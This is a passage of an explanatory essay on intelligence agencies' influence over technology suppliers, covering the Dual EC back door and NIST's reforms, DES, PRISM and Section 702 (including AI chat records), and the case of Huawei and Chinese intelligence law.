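Whoever chose the points could, mathematically, have kept d, and experiments have shown that d is enough to break real connections. Kelsey's emails show that the NSA supplied the points and discouraged an open way of choosing them. Nobody has proved that the NSA kept or used d. Outsiders cannot settle this by calculation, because finding d from P and Q would mean solving the problem whose difficulty makes the curve secure.

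Even so, the case against the agency is strong. The Snowden documents describe a programme to "influence policies, standards and specification" for commercial encryption and to insert weaknesses into products. The New York Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw, and that the agency privately called its campaign for the standard "a challenge in finesse". A March 2007 revision also helped attackers by adding a step that made the back door work in programs that mixed extra data into the state, which had often defeated it by accident in the first version. The step was officially meant to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done this better.

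George said the NSA wanted Dual EC for its own equipment and needed it in the standard so that the equipment could be certified. By his account, the agency expected nobody else to use a method so ugly and slow, and did not mind if others chose their own points. This innocent explanation accounts for the NSA's wish to keep its points in the standard, but not for a payment to make Dual EC the default in a commercial toolkit, where an option would have served government customers just as well. It also does not explain why Johnson could not talk about a safer Q.

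The experts on NIST's review did not fully agree. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that NIST or the NSA had deliberately tried to undermine the method. Threatpost's *NSA Official* reports that Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former director of research, called the agency's continued support for Dual EC "regrettable" in a mathematics journal in 2015 and admitted that it cast suspicion on the NSA's other standards work. A group of cryptographers replied in the Notices of the AMS (2015) that he had never directly denied the back door.

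Felten's judgement seems the better one. An honest designer could have removed all doubt with almost no effort by publishing a seed, and the NSA had been asked about the points as early as 2004. Its refusal is much easier to explain if it held d.

### DES, where the hidden hand did both

The NSA had been secretive about an earlier standard, with a more mixed result. In the 1970s NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had developed from an earlier cipher, Lucifer. The NSA secretly advised on it. The final version had a key of only 56 bits and new S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. Nobody explained the new tables, and for years cryptographers suspected that they hid a weakness.

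The new S-boxes, unlike Lucifer's, turned out to resist differential cryptanalysis, which recovers a key by studying how small changes in a message alter the encrypted text. Academic researchers discovered the technique later, but the designers had evidently known of it long before it became public.

The key, however, shrank to 56 bits, from a proposed 64 according to Felten and from Lucifer's 128 according to Lipner. Removing eight bits cuts the work of an exhaustive search by a factor of 256, and removing 72 cuts it by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Felten knew of no technical justification for the cut, while Lipner notes that a short key made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the day. By the mid-1990s, searching all the keys had become practical.

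An outsider who suspected in 1977 that the NSA had weakened DES would have been wrong about the S-boxes but right about the key. She could at least see how long the key was and estimate what breaking it would cost. The short key also helped any state with enough computers, not just the United States. A Dual EC back door would have been invisible in use and available only to those with d, which makes it more attractive to an intelligence agency and much harder for a customer to allow for. DES also shows why NIST could not simply stop listening to the NSA, whose advice on the S-boxes had made everybody safer.

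### NIST's repairs

Days after the newspaper reports of September 2013, NIST advised against using Dual EC. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, a website on the affair, NIST removed the method from a draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015. NIST also asked its advisory committee for an outside review, and the committee recruited seven experts, including Felten, Lipner and the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel.

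The NSA sent nobody to the experts' main meeting, and the experts could read NIST's correspondence with the agency only after the agency had cleared it. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but that he had too little information to say whether it had been complicit. Felten believed that NIST had acted in good faith. NIST's own staff gave the most useful diagnosis. They had asked whether they thought there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise a method that could have one. They could have answered the second question with mathematics alone, without guessing at the NSA's character.

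NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology told NIST to hire more cryptographers, to be ready to reject the NSA's advice, and to choose standards through open competitions where it could. NIST had no expert on elliptic curves on its staff when it adopted Dual EC. It had already run two admired competitions, one for the cipher that replaced DES and one for a new hash function, a method of computing short fingerprints of data. In both, teams from around the world submitted designs and spent years attacking one another's. The NSA can still take part in a competition, but a weakness hidden in a design would have to escape the notice of rival teams looking for flaws.

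NIST began to require that its standards acknowledge any contribution or authorship by the NSA, and it finalised its revised procedures in March 2016. A 2010 version of its formal agreement with the NSA had already dropped a 1989 clause that let either agency take a dispute over a standard as high as the President and stopped NIST from acting until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought that clause came close to a veto. NIST's revised draft of its procedures left the agreement unchanged, according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, a mathematician's blog post. NIST also still had to consult the NSA, since only Congress could lift that duty.

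The suspicion spread to standards that may be sound. NIST also recommends 15 elliptic curves for digital signatures, and the NSA chose the seeds used to generate them. Felten saw no evidence of a weakness but could not rule one out, and he urged NIST to generate new curves in public. Preneel reported that most experts believed the existing curves had no back door.

### Simon and Speck

The damage was clearest at ISO. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power, and it later asked ISO to standardise them. Delegates from several countries, including US allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted. Some said they did not trust the designers and complained that the NSA would not fully explain its design choices. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions in 2017, and the ISO committee dropped the rest in 2018.

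Nobody had broken the full ciphers, and the committee might have accepted the same designs from a university. The rejection is much better evidence of lost trust than the angry statements of 2013, because official delegations voted on a technical question and turned down something that might have been useful. ISO had accepted Dual EC from the Americans in 2005 with far less argument. The distrust was not universal, since another ISO committee included both ciphers in standards for radio tags in the same year as the rejection.

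### How far trust had recovered by 2026

NIST's largest test since then has been post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. NIST invited designs from anyone in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024. The most important, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. An international team, mostly based in Europe, designed it and learned from Dual EC. ML-KEM generates its main public constant afresh for each key from a random seed, so it has no fixed constant like Dual EC's Q that someone could have chosen badly.

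Bernstein, still unconvinced, went to court in 2022 to obtain records of NIST's dealings with the NSA. In 2023 he argued that NIST had miscounted the computation an attack would need and so overstated the security of ML-KEM's smallest version. Dustin Moody, the mathematician who led the project at NIST, replied that reasonable experts could differ and that NIST did not accept the analysis. Bernstein had a stake in the contest because he had worked on a rival to ML-KEM, though he had also worked on one of the designs NIST chose. Other cryptographers can check the disputed count for themselves, as they never could with the origin of Q.

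Supporters of the new standards add that the NSA requires the largest version of ML-KEM for America's own secret systems. George said something similar about Dual EC, which is a reason for caution, but the argument is stronger for ML-KEM. The NSA could use Dual EC safely as long as it alone had d. If it knew of a mathematical weakness in ML-KEM, it would be putting American secrets at risk, because China could find the same weakness. The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 raise a separate worry about whether the mathematics is sound, rather than about tampering.

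The use of its newer standards suggests that NIST has regained most of its standing. The major browsers use its ML-KEM standard by default, although they pair it with an older method so that an attacker has to break both. The German and French security agencies also recommend such pairing, citing how new the mathematics is. In 2025, South Korea selected its own post-quantum algorithms and China began looking for some. Distrust of Washington may have influenced both decisions, but so may industrial policy. The NSA has regained less of its standing. People accept NIST's new standards largely because they can see who designed them and who tried to break them, and a cipher from the NSA alone would probably still meet the objections that defeated Simon and Speck.

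## The telephone companies and PRISM: cooperation, compulsion and the loss of customers

Crypto AG and Dual EC gave agencies a way to read messages that customers had encrypted. Telephone and internet companies carry or store huge numbers of messages that they can copy in readable form, so an agency needs only their help. Some American companies helped as a favour, and others because the law compelled them, most famously in PRISM, an NSA programme that newspapers revealed in June 2013 from Snowden's documents. Forecasters expected the revelations to cost American technology companies tens of billions of dollars.

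### From telegrams to Room 641A

In August 1945, Army codebreakers asked RCA, ITT and Western Union for copies of the international telegrams they carried. The executives agreed against their lawyers' advice, and in 1947 the defence secretary assured RCA and ITT that the Truman administration would protect them from prosecution. The NSA inherited the programme, called SHAMROCK, and ran it until 1975. By the end, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. Frank Church's Senate committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s, called SHAMROCK "probably the largest governmental interception program affecting Americans ever undertaken".

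Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government now had to show a secret court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration found this requirement too burdensome and collected international communications without the court's approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts. It needed the telephone companies for this, above all AT&T, which had played no part in SHAMROCK.

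Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, supplied the best early evidence. In 2006 he gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation wiring documents for a locked room, 641A, in the company's Folsom Street building. A device called a splitter divided the light in the fibre-optic cables that carried internet traffic, making two copies of the traffic. One went on to its destination, and the other went into the room, which held equipment for sorting large volumes of data. Klein could not enter the room, so he knew what went in but not what the NSA kept.

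The New York Times and ProPublica reported much of the remaining detail in August 2015, using Snowden's documents. NSA officials had praised AT&T's "extreme willingness to help" and reminded colleagues visiting its sites to be polite, since this was a partnership. The company had installed surveillance equipment at at least 17 internet hubs in the United States. The documents referred to AT&T by a code name, and the reporters identified the company by matching details such as the date of an undersea cable repair.

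AT&T had some choice, at least before 2007. Another telephone company, Qwest, refused to hand over customers' calling records without a court order, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive. The executive was then facing insider trading charges and had reasons to look principled, but nobody has shown that Qwest took part.

AT&T's customers sued, and in July 2006 a federal judge, Vaughn Walker, let the case go ahead. Congress stopped it two years later with a law that required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified that a company had acted on a written assurance that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. Supporters argued that companies had helped in good faith during an emergency and would hesitate next time if they had to pay damages. Senator Arlen Specter proposed making the government the defendant instead, which would have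 protected the companies and kept the cases alive. The Senate rejected his proposal, and Walker dismissed dozens of suits in 2009. The immunity thus ended the proceedings most likely to establish in public what the companies had done.

Few subscribers seem to have left. AT&T's wireless business grew from about 61 million customers at the end of 2006, the year Klein went public, to about 70 million a year later. These figures rule out a mass departure, but they can't show how many people left in protest, because AT&T had also become the only American network to sell the iPhone.

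### How Section 702 works

The 2008 law that gave the companies immunity also created Section 702, the part of FISA under which PRISM operates. Section 702 lets the government target foreigners abroad through companies in the United States. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to the surveillance court, with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. If the court approves, the government can issue directives to companies for up to a year. The judges review the rules but do not approve individual targets.

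Suppose an NSA analyst wants the emails of an official in a foreign trade ministry. She records why she believes that he is a foreigner abroad and that his messages will contain foreign intelligence. That term covers information about a foreign power that relates to American defence or foreign affairs, so she need not suspect him of a crime. The FBI then sends his email address, called a "selector", to his email provider. A directive requires the provider to hand over messages to and from that address and to keep the matter secret. The provider can challenge the directive only before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

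If an American has written to the official, the agencies collect her messages too. They call this incidental collection, and according to Fortune (2023) none of them keeps data on how often it happens. They are not allowed to target her through the official, but under certain rules they can later search the collected messages for her name. The FBI used 7,413 search terms relating to Americans in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

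*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a law review article, distinguishes PRISM from upstream collection. PRISM, which officials now call downstream collection, obtains messages from companies that store them, such as Google. Upstream collection copies data as it passes through the internet's main cables. In 2011 the surveillance court found that the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 91% of them from providers.

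### The dispute over "direct access"

In the first reports on PRISM, by contrast, the Guardian wrote on 6 June 2013 that the NSA had direct access to the systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies, and the Washington Post wrote that the agency was tapping into their central servers. Both relied on an NSA training presentation that listed nine companies and described collection "directly from the servers". Larry Page, Google's chief executive, replied that Google had given no government direct access to its servers and that he had never heard of PRISM.

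He was probably telling the truth. PRISM was the NSA's internal name, and "directly" in the presentation seems to have meant that the data came from the companies rather than from the cables. Google explained that it delivered data itself, usually by secure file transfer, after its lawyers had reviewed the demand. The Post soon softened its wording. The correction matters because an agency that could browse the servers could read anybody's mail without the company knowing.

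The denials were also easy to misunderstand. Page said that the NSA could not fetch users' emails itself, but a German user still would not know whether Google would give his emails to the agency.

Yahoo's case shows how strongly the government could compel companies to cooperate. In 2007 Yahoo refused a directive under a temporary forerunner of Section 702, arguing that the law was unconstitutional. The secret court ruled against it, the government threatened a fine of $250,000 a day, and in 2008 Yahoo complied and lost its appeal. It could not tell its users any of this until 2014, so in 2013 it looked no more resistant than companies that had never objected. The law did leave companies some choice about how easy to make the process. The New York Times reported in June 2013 that Twitter had declined to build a more convenient system for delivering data, while Google and Facebook had discussed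 one with officials.

### What people stopped looking up

*Chilling Effects*, a 2016 paper by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, compared monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles before and after the revelations, from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney chose the articles, on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, using a list of terrorism terms that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views fell by 20 to 30%, depending on the method, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar drop.

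The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn readers to Wikipedia articles about terrorism just before the leaks, so some decline was likely anyway. The comparison groups help account for changes across Wikipedia, but not for fading interest in terrorism. Page counts also don't identify the readers or where they lived.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms, covering 11 countries in the first version of their paper and 41 in a later one. They paid people to rate how likely each term was to get a searcher into trouble with the government or embarrass her in front of a friend. After June 2013, searches for terms that the raters thought might cause trouble with the government fell slightly relative to the others, by roughly two points on Google's 0-to-100 index. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms also fell, which news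 about terrorism cannot easily explain.

Google's index measures a term's share of searches, so a person who moved a sensitive search to another search engine looks the same in the data as one who stopped making it. DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, grew quickly that summer. Marthews also ran a campaign against mass surveillance, but the data are public, so others can check the work.

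Both studies suggest that some people became more careful about what they looked up while continuing to use the same services. Similarly, in a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 30% of American adults said they had taken at least one step to hide their information from the government, most often a minor one such as changing a privacy setting. A company that counted only its active users would have missed most of this caution.

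### The missing billions

In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud computing companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years, assuming they lost 10% or 20% of the foreign market to competitors. ITIF drew on a survey by an industry group, the Cloud Security Alliance, for these assumptions. Of the 207 respondents outside the United States, 10% said they had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56% said they were less likely to use one. James Staten of the research company Forrester also counted American customers and other kinds of computing services, and thought the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016.

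Amazon's cloud division, the largest cloud provider, took in $3.1 billion in 2013 and $12.2 billion in 2016. Its revenue from 2014 through 2016 totaled about $25 billion, less than ITIF's upper estimate of what the industry would lose. European providers gained little from any distrust of their American rivals. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated that their share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

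Growth on this scale could still hide lost sales. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by about 58% a year between 2013 and 2016. If it would have risen by 63% a year without the leaks, a figure invented for the example, it would have reached $13.4 billion in 2016, and the leaks would have reduced it by about a tenth without anybody noticing. ITIF itself said in 2015 that the damage would probably far exceed its first estimate. But the larger forecasts look badly wrong. They predicted three years of purchases from what annoyed customers said in the summer of 2013, even though few suppliers could match the Americans on price and range.

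### Brazil, Germany and the European courts

Governments did move some contracts away from American companies. In December 2013 Brazil chose the Swedish company Saab over Boeing to supply 36 fighter jets, a deal then worth about $4.5 billion. President Dilma Rousseff had cancelled a state visit to Washington that autumn after learning that the NSA had spied on her. A Brazilian official told Reuters anonymously, "The NSA problem ruined it for the Americans." Officially, Brazil cited cost, performance and Saab's readiness to share technology, all serious considerations. The anonymous official's explanation is plausible given the timing, but nobody outside the government knows whether Boeing would otherwise have won. No one had accused Boeing of helping the NSA spy on Brazil, so if it did lose the order over the scandal, it lost because it was an American company.

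A more direct example came in June 2014, when Germany's interior ministry said it would end a contract under which Verizon, another American telephone company, provided network services to government offices. The ministry cited ties between companies and foreign intelligence agencies, though a preference for a domestic supplier may also have contributed to the decision. Deutsche Telekom, partly owned by the German state, took over the work.

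PRISM had wider effects through the courts. European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if the data remain adequately protected. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained in 2013 that Facebook's transfers to America failed this test because of PRISM. In October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement that thousands of companies relied on for such transfers. The court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

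The European Commission negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, and the court struck that down too, in Schrems II in July 2020. This time it examined Section 702 directly. It found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court.

Data kept flowing after both judgments. Companies switched to standard contracts approved by the Commission, which the court had upheld on condition that exporters checked the protection in each case. Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion in May 2023 for transfers under such contracts and ordered it to suspend them, but a third agreement was in place before the suspension took effect. The Schrems cases made distrust costly for American companies but persuaded few Europeans to stop using their services.

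The third agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, rests on an order by President Biden that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. The order also created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The attorney general appoints its judges, and a complainant never learns whether he was watched. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the court's independence and the adequacy of the safeguards on bulk collection. The EU's General Court rejected his claims in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). It assessed the law as it stood when the Commission approved the agreement in July 2023.

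Latombe's appeal was still pending in November 2026, when more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Schrems was drafting a new challenge after the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' promises under the framework. His group, noyb, ran the headline *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. A Commission official replied that the ruling chiefly concerned the commercial side of the agreement, not government access. That is a fair answer about the ruling, but the agreement still has the weakness that a president can revoke Biden's order without asking Congress.

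### The companies' repairs

The companies first asked to publish how many orders they received. Several went to the surveillance court in 2013, and in January 2014 the government agreed to let them publish the numbers as ranges. For the first half of 2013, Yahoo reported that orders for content had affected between 30,000 and 30,999 accounts. Microsoft's range began at 15,000 and Google's at 9,000. Each company had hundreds of millions of users, so these figures were strong evidence against the fear that PRISM collected everyone's email.

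Ranges are much less informative about change. A company that received three demands in one period and 240 in the next would report 0–249 both times. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers, including zero if it had received none. It lost on appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying traffic from the private cables that linked Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. The companies had not agreed to this and apparently did not know about it. Google sped up work on encrypting its links, Yahoo said it had finished encrypting its own by the end of March 2014, and Microsoft promised to do the same. Encryption makes tapped traffic hard to read, but the companies hold the keys, so an agency can still serve them with an order for the data.

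A company compelled to help can also weaken its own defences. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming mail for information American officials wanted, and that its head of security resigned over it. Yahoo called the article misleading and said that no such scanning existed on its systems. This denial did not rule out scanning in 2015, and users had no way to check.

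End-to-end encryption gives stronger protection because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. WhatsApp introduced it for all its users in 2016 and can't hand over the content of messages it can't read. An ordinary chatbot can't work this way because the company's computers have to process the user's words in readable form to produce an answer.

Lawsuits worked better against ordinary police demands than against secret surveillance. Microsoft refused a warrant for emails stored in Ireland and won on appeal in 2016, though Congress overrode the result with the CLOUD Act two years later. Yahoo lost its challenge to secret surveillance in 2008, which gave the government a precedent to use against other companies.

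Some companies tried to get around the secrecy with warrant canaries. A company regularly publishes a statement that it has never received a certain kind of secret order, then drops the statement when one arrives. The theory is that the government can forbid a company to disclose an order but cannot force it to lie. Reddit's canary disappeared from its report in March 2016. Its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way, and most readers concluded that Reddit had received a secret order.

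When a company drops its warrant canary, a statement that it has received no secret order, the reason is usually unclear. Apple wrote in 2013 that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered business records, but it left the sentence out of its reports the next year. It may have received an order, or its lawyers may have adopted the new rules on reporting orders in ranges. Canary Watch, a project that tracked these statements, closed in 2016 because companies changed their wording so often that outsiders could not interpret it. No court has settled whether a company may drop its canary after receiving an order.

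Keeping less data proved more dependable, because users don't have to trust a company to resist an order for records it doesn't have. Geofence warrants, which demand a list of everyone near a crime scene, made up over a quarter of the American warrants Google received. Google then changed how it stored location records so that it could no longer comply (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*).

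### A wider law, and an expired one

Section 702 applies only to an "electronic communication service provider". In a ruling released in 2023, the surveillance court found that one company's service fell outside that definition, although other services from the same company fell within it. The blog emptywheel (2023) explains that the judge looked at what the service did with customers' communications rather than the kind of company that ran it. The company's name is secret, but the New York Times reported that the case concerned a data centre.

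Congress closed the gap in April 2024. The law now also covers any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempts hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Luke Hogg, of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Blaze News that the law now covered cloud services and data centres. Critics feared that it might also cover an office landlord or a repair firm with access to a tenant's router. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the kind of provider in the court case, but the executive branch could abandon that promise. A reform bill in Congress would repeal the wider definition.

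The law has lapsed. It was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but President Trump signed a ten-day extension (CBS News, *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*), and Congress then moved the date to 12 June (U.S. Congress, 2026). A third attempt to extend it failed, with opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). Collection did not stop, because the statute lets the government keep using any approval the court has already given. The present approval runs until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

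In late November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress met. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics wanted major reforms first, above all a warrant requirement. They were arguing without an important surveillance court ruling. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the administration had missed the legal deadline in September for declassifying it.

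According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), companies must still obey directives in the meantime, though some legislators feared that a company might go to court and stop supplying data while the case lasted. They had some reason to worry. When the law nearly lapsed in April 2024, Techdirt reported, two unnamed providers told the government that they would stop complying, so both had evidently been helping because they had to.

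### AI chat records

No public ruling has established that Section 702 covers chatbots, but it very probably does. FISA takes two of its categories of provider from the ordinary law on stored communications: services that let people send messages, and services that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies fall into at least one of these categories, and that prompts and answers count as the contents of communications. In 2025 a federal agent cited the stored communications law when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records, although Pfefferkorn notes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. OpenAI tells users that the government can use FISA to request content.

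The 2024 amendment therefore matters less for frontier labs, which the law probably covered already, than for the companies that house their computers, which it might not have covered. The amendment's wider definition may let an agency approach one of these companies without the lab's knowledge, though encryption would limit what the agency could read there.

Such demands still seem to be rare. The government had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 89,138 in 2013. OpenAI's range for late 2025 goes up to 249 accounts. Even if each account belonged to a different target, they would be less than 0.1% of the total. Yahoo's figure for the first half of 2013 was more than a hundred times OpenAI's maximum.

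The published ranges don't cover every conversation with a chatbot. Google's national security figures combine Gemini, its AI model, with email and everything else it offers, and a person who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft may appear in Microsoft's numbers. The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported 13 ordinary demands for content in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. National security demands could have grown just as fast without leaving the lowest range.

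A range that starts at zero can't serve as a canary either. A careful lawyer would advise a company to report "0–249" from the beginning, even if it had received no secret orders and was arguably free to say so, because switching to the range later would suggest that it had received some.

Foreign users are the most exposed, because the law permits the government to target them without a warrant. Americans are better protected when they use a chatbot than when they use email. The government can collect an American's emails when she writes to a foreign target, but her chatbot conversations usually involve no other person. That protection weakens when she shares an account with someone abroad, or when a target lets an AI agent read an inbox containing her messages. Just Security also raises the possibility that the agencies could use AI to choose more targets. If the surveillance court has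 considered this, its reasoning is classified.

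## Huawei and DeepSeek: suppliers judged by the laws of their home state

American technology companies kept most of their foreign customers after Snowden's documents exposed PRISM. Many democracies excluded Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, from their newest networks, although nobody has publicly proved that it spied for China. They based their decisions mainly on what the Chinese state could order the company to do. From 2025, several of them applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, and China applied it to the American chipmaker Nvidia.

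### Exclusion without public proof

Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987, and it grew into the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment. In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives advised American operators to avoid Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival. The committee published no proof of spying, but it complained that the companies would not explain their relations with the Chinese government. The committee put further material in a classified annex.

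Australia went further in August 2018, barring from its 5G mobile networks any supplier likely to receive foreign government orders that conflicted with Australian law. In practice, this meant Huawei and ZTE. Simeon Gilding, a former senior official in Australia's signals intelligence agency, later said his colleagues had imagined that they could give orders to a company supplying 5G equipment, and asked what they could do to its customers and whether anyone could stop them. They concluded that "we could be awesome" and that nobody would know.

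Judging suppliers by the laws of their home state has a practical basis. Operators keep network equipment for many years, and the manufacturer sends software updates throughout, so equipment that passes inspection today can be compromised later. By the time proof of spying appears, the equipment may be in thousands of masts. But a supplier can't refute this argument by behaving well, and the argument applies to any company from a state with skilled spies. Governments that use it are therefore also judging which states are likely to be hostile.

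Journalists have reported more specific accusations. In 2018 Le Monde wrote that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters, where Huawei had supplied equipment, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. American officials told the Wall Street Journal in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter networks through the interfaces that manufacturers build for police wiretaps. In the most serious report, from 2021, former officials told Bloomberg that Australian intelligence had traced a 2012 breach to a Huawei software update containing malicious code, apparently the work of Chinese agents among the company's technicians. Huawei denied all of these accusations, and no government has published the technical evidence outsiders would need to check them.

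### What Article 7 requires

Those who suspect Chinese suppliers of helping China's intelligence agencies can cite the country's National Intelligence Law of June 2017. Under Article 7, organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation from Tanner, 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Tanner, a specialist in Chinese policing and security, points out that earlier Chinese laws mostly obliged people to help catch foreign spies, whereas this one obliges them to help China's own intelligence gathering.

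China's National Intelligence Law doesn't define "intelligence work", so the term could cover almost any national interest, including economic development. The law punishes people who "obstruct" this work but doesn't distinguish obstruction from failure to help. A company can complain if an agency exceeds its powers, though perhaps only to the agency itself. The drafters softened the text slightly by removing "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, but the duty still covers companies as organisations and their employees as citizens.

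Huawei's defence relies on the words "according to law". The Beijing law firm Zhong Lun advised it in May 2018 that no Chinese law lets officials demand back doors in network equipment. SecurityWeek reported that John Suffolk, Huawei's head of cyber security, went further and told British members of parliament that no law in China obliged the company to work with the government on "anything whatsoever". He conceded that the wording was unclear and that Huawei had needed legal advice to interpret it.

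Zhong Lun's legal advice to Huawei is weaker than the company has suggested. The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed the advice and called it sound, but said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law, according to the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* A Huawei executive in Poland nevertheless promoted the review as an independent legal opinion. *Lawfare by proxy*, by the Czech China-research project Sinopsis, also notes that Zhong Lun's managing partner is a Communist Party official within the firm. In a statement to the German parliament, Pieke, Drinhausen and Ohlberg call the State Security Law the most important part of the system and object that Huawei's experts left it out.

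A deeper objection is that the law's wording hardly matters. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that a Chinese company could not rely on the courts to protect it from a determined security agency, whatever the statute. Pieke and colleagues conclude that Chinese political practice, together with the law, allows the party-state to pressure companies into granting access. If they are right, Huawei was in much the same position before 2017, and Article 7 is better evidence of what Beijing expects from companies than of a new power over them.

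Huawei has also said that no government ever asked it to do intelligence work. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) compares this claim with the text of Article 7, which also requires people to keep any intelligence secrets they know about. A company that had received such a request would have to deny it, so outsiders can learn very little from the denial.

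Other countries have laws with a similar purpose. Oxford Law Blogs' *The National Security Risks Over Huawei and its 5G Network* (2019) compares the Chinese law with Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 and finds that neither system lets people appeal the outcome of an internal review to an ordinary court. Guo Ping, then Huawei's chairman, argued that the greater danger was the American CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad (South China Morning Post's *Which is the bigger security risk?*). Section 702 also compels secret help, though with some court oversight. A ministry in Brasília or Jakarta that fears being the target may see that oversight as a modest difference.

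### The evaluation centre in Banbury

Britain had allowed Huawei into its networks by 2005 and tried to manage the risk through inspection. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a branch of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directed it and chose which products it examined. The centre's staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

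An oversight board, chaired by the NCSC's chief executive with a Huawei executive as deputy, supervised the centre from 2014. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering. The most serious problems they found, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), were administrative. Headquarters had been late renewing a letter that delegated authority to the centre's director, and six of nine hardware deliveries had missed their deadlines. The board judged that neither problem had damaged the centre's work.

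Analysts in Banbury could read Huawei's source code and test attacks on its equipment in copies of British operators' networks. They completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019, enough to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Few governments have had such access to a foreign supplier's designs.

The centre nevertheless struggled to show that it was examining the right software. A network device runs a binary, a machine-readable file that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Reading harmless source code proves little if the binary in the network was built from something else. To rule this out, the analysts wanted to compile the code themselves and obtain a binary equivalent to the one Huawei had shipped.

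According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), some of Huawei's tools produced different results from the same source code, and its build computers contained leftovers from earlier projects. By the end of 2018, only one product had a build that others could repeat, and no British operator had been able to install that version. In 2020, Huawei supplied matching source code and binaries for eight product builds and promised to do so for all carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020.

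The quality of the code was a larger problem. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, including default passwords and memory errors that an attacker could reach from outside. Some serious flaws remained from earlier versions. Many products depended on an old operating system in which a single flaw could expose every program on the device. Huawei had rejected the centre's criticism of its processes in 2016. It later promised to spend $2 billion on improving them, but the board found no detailed plan for the spending.

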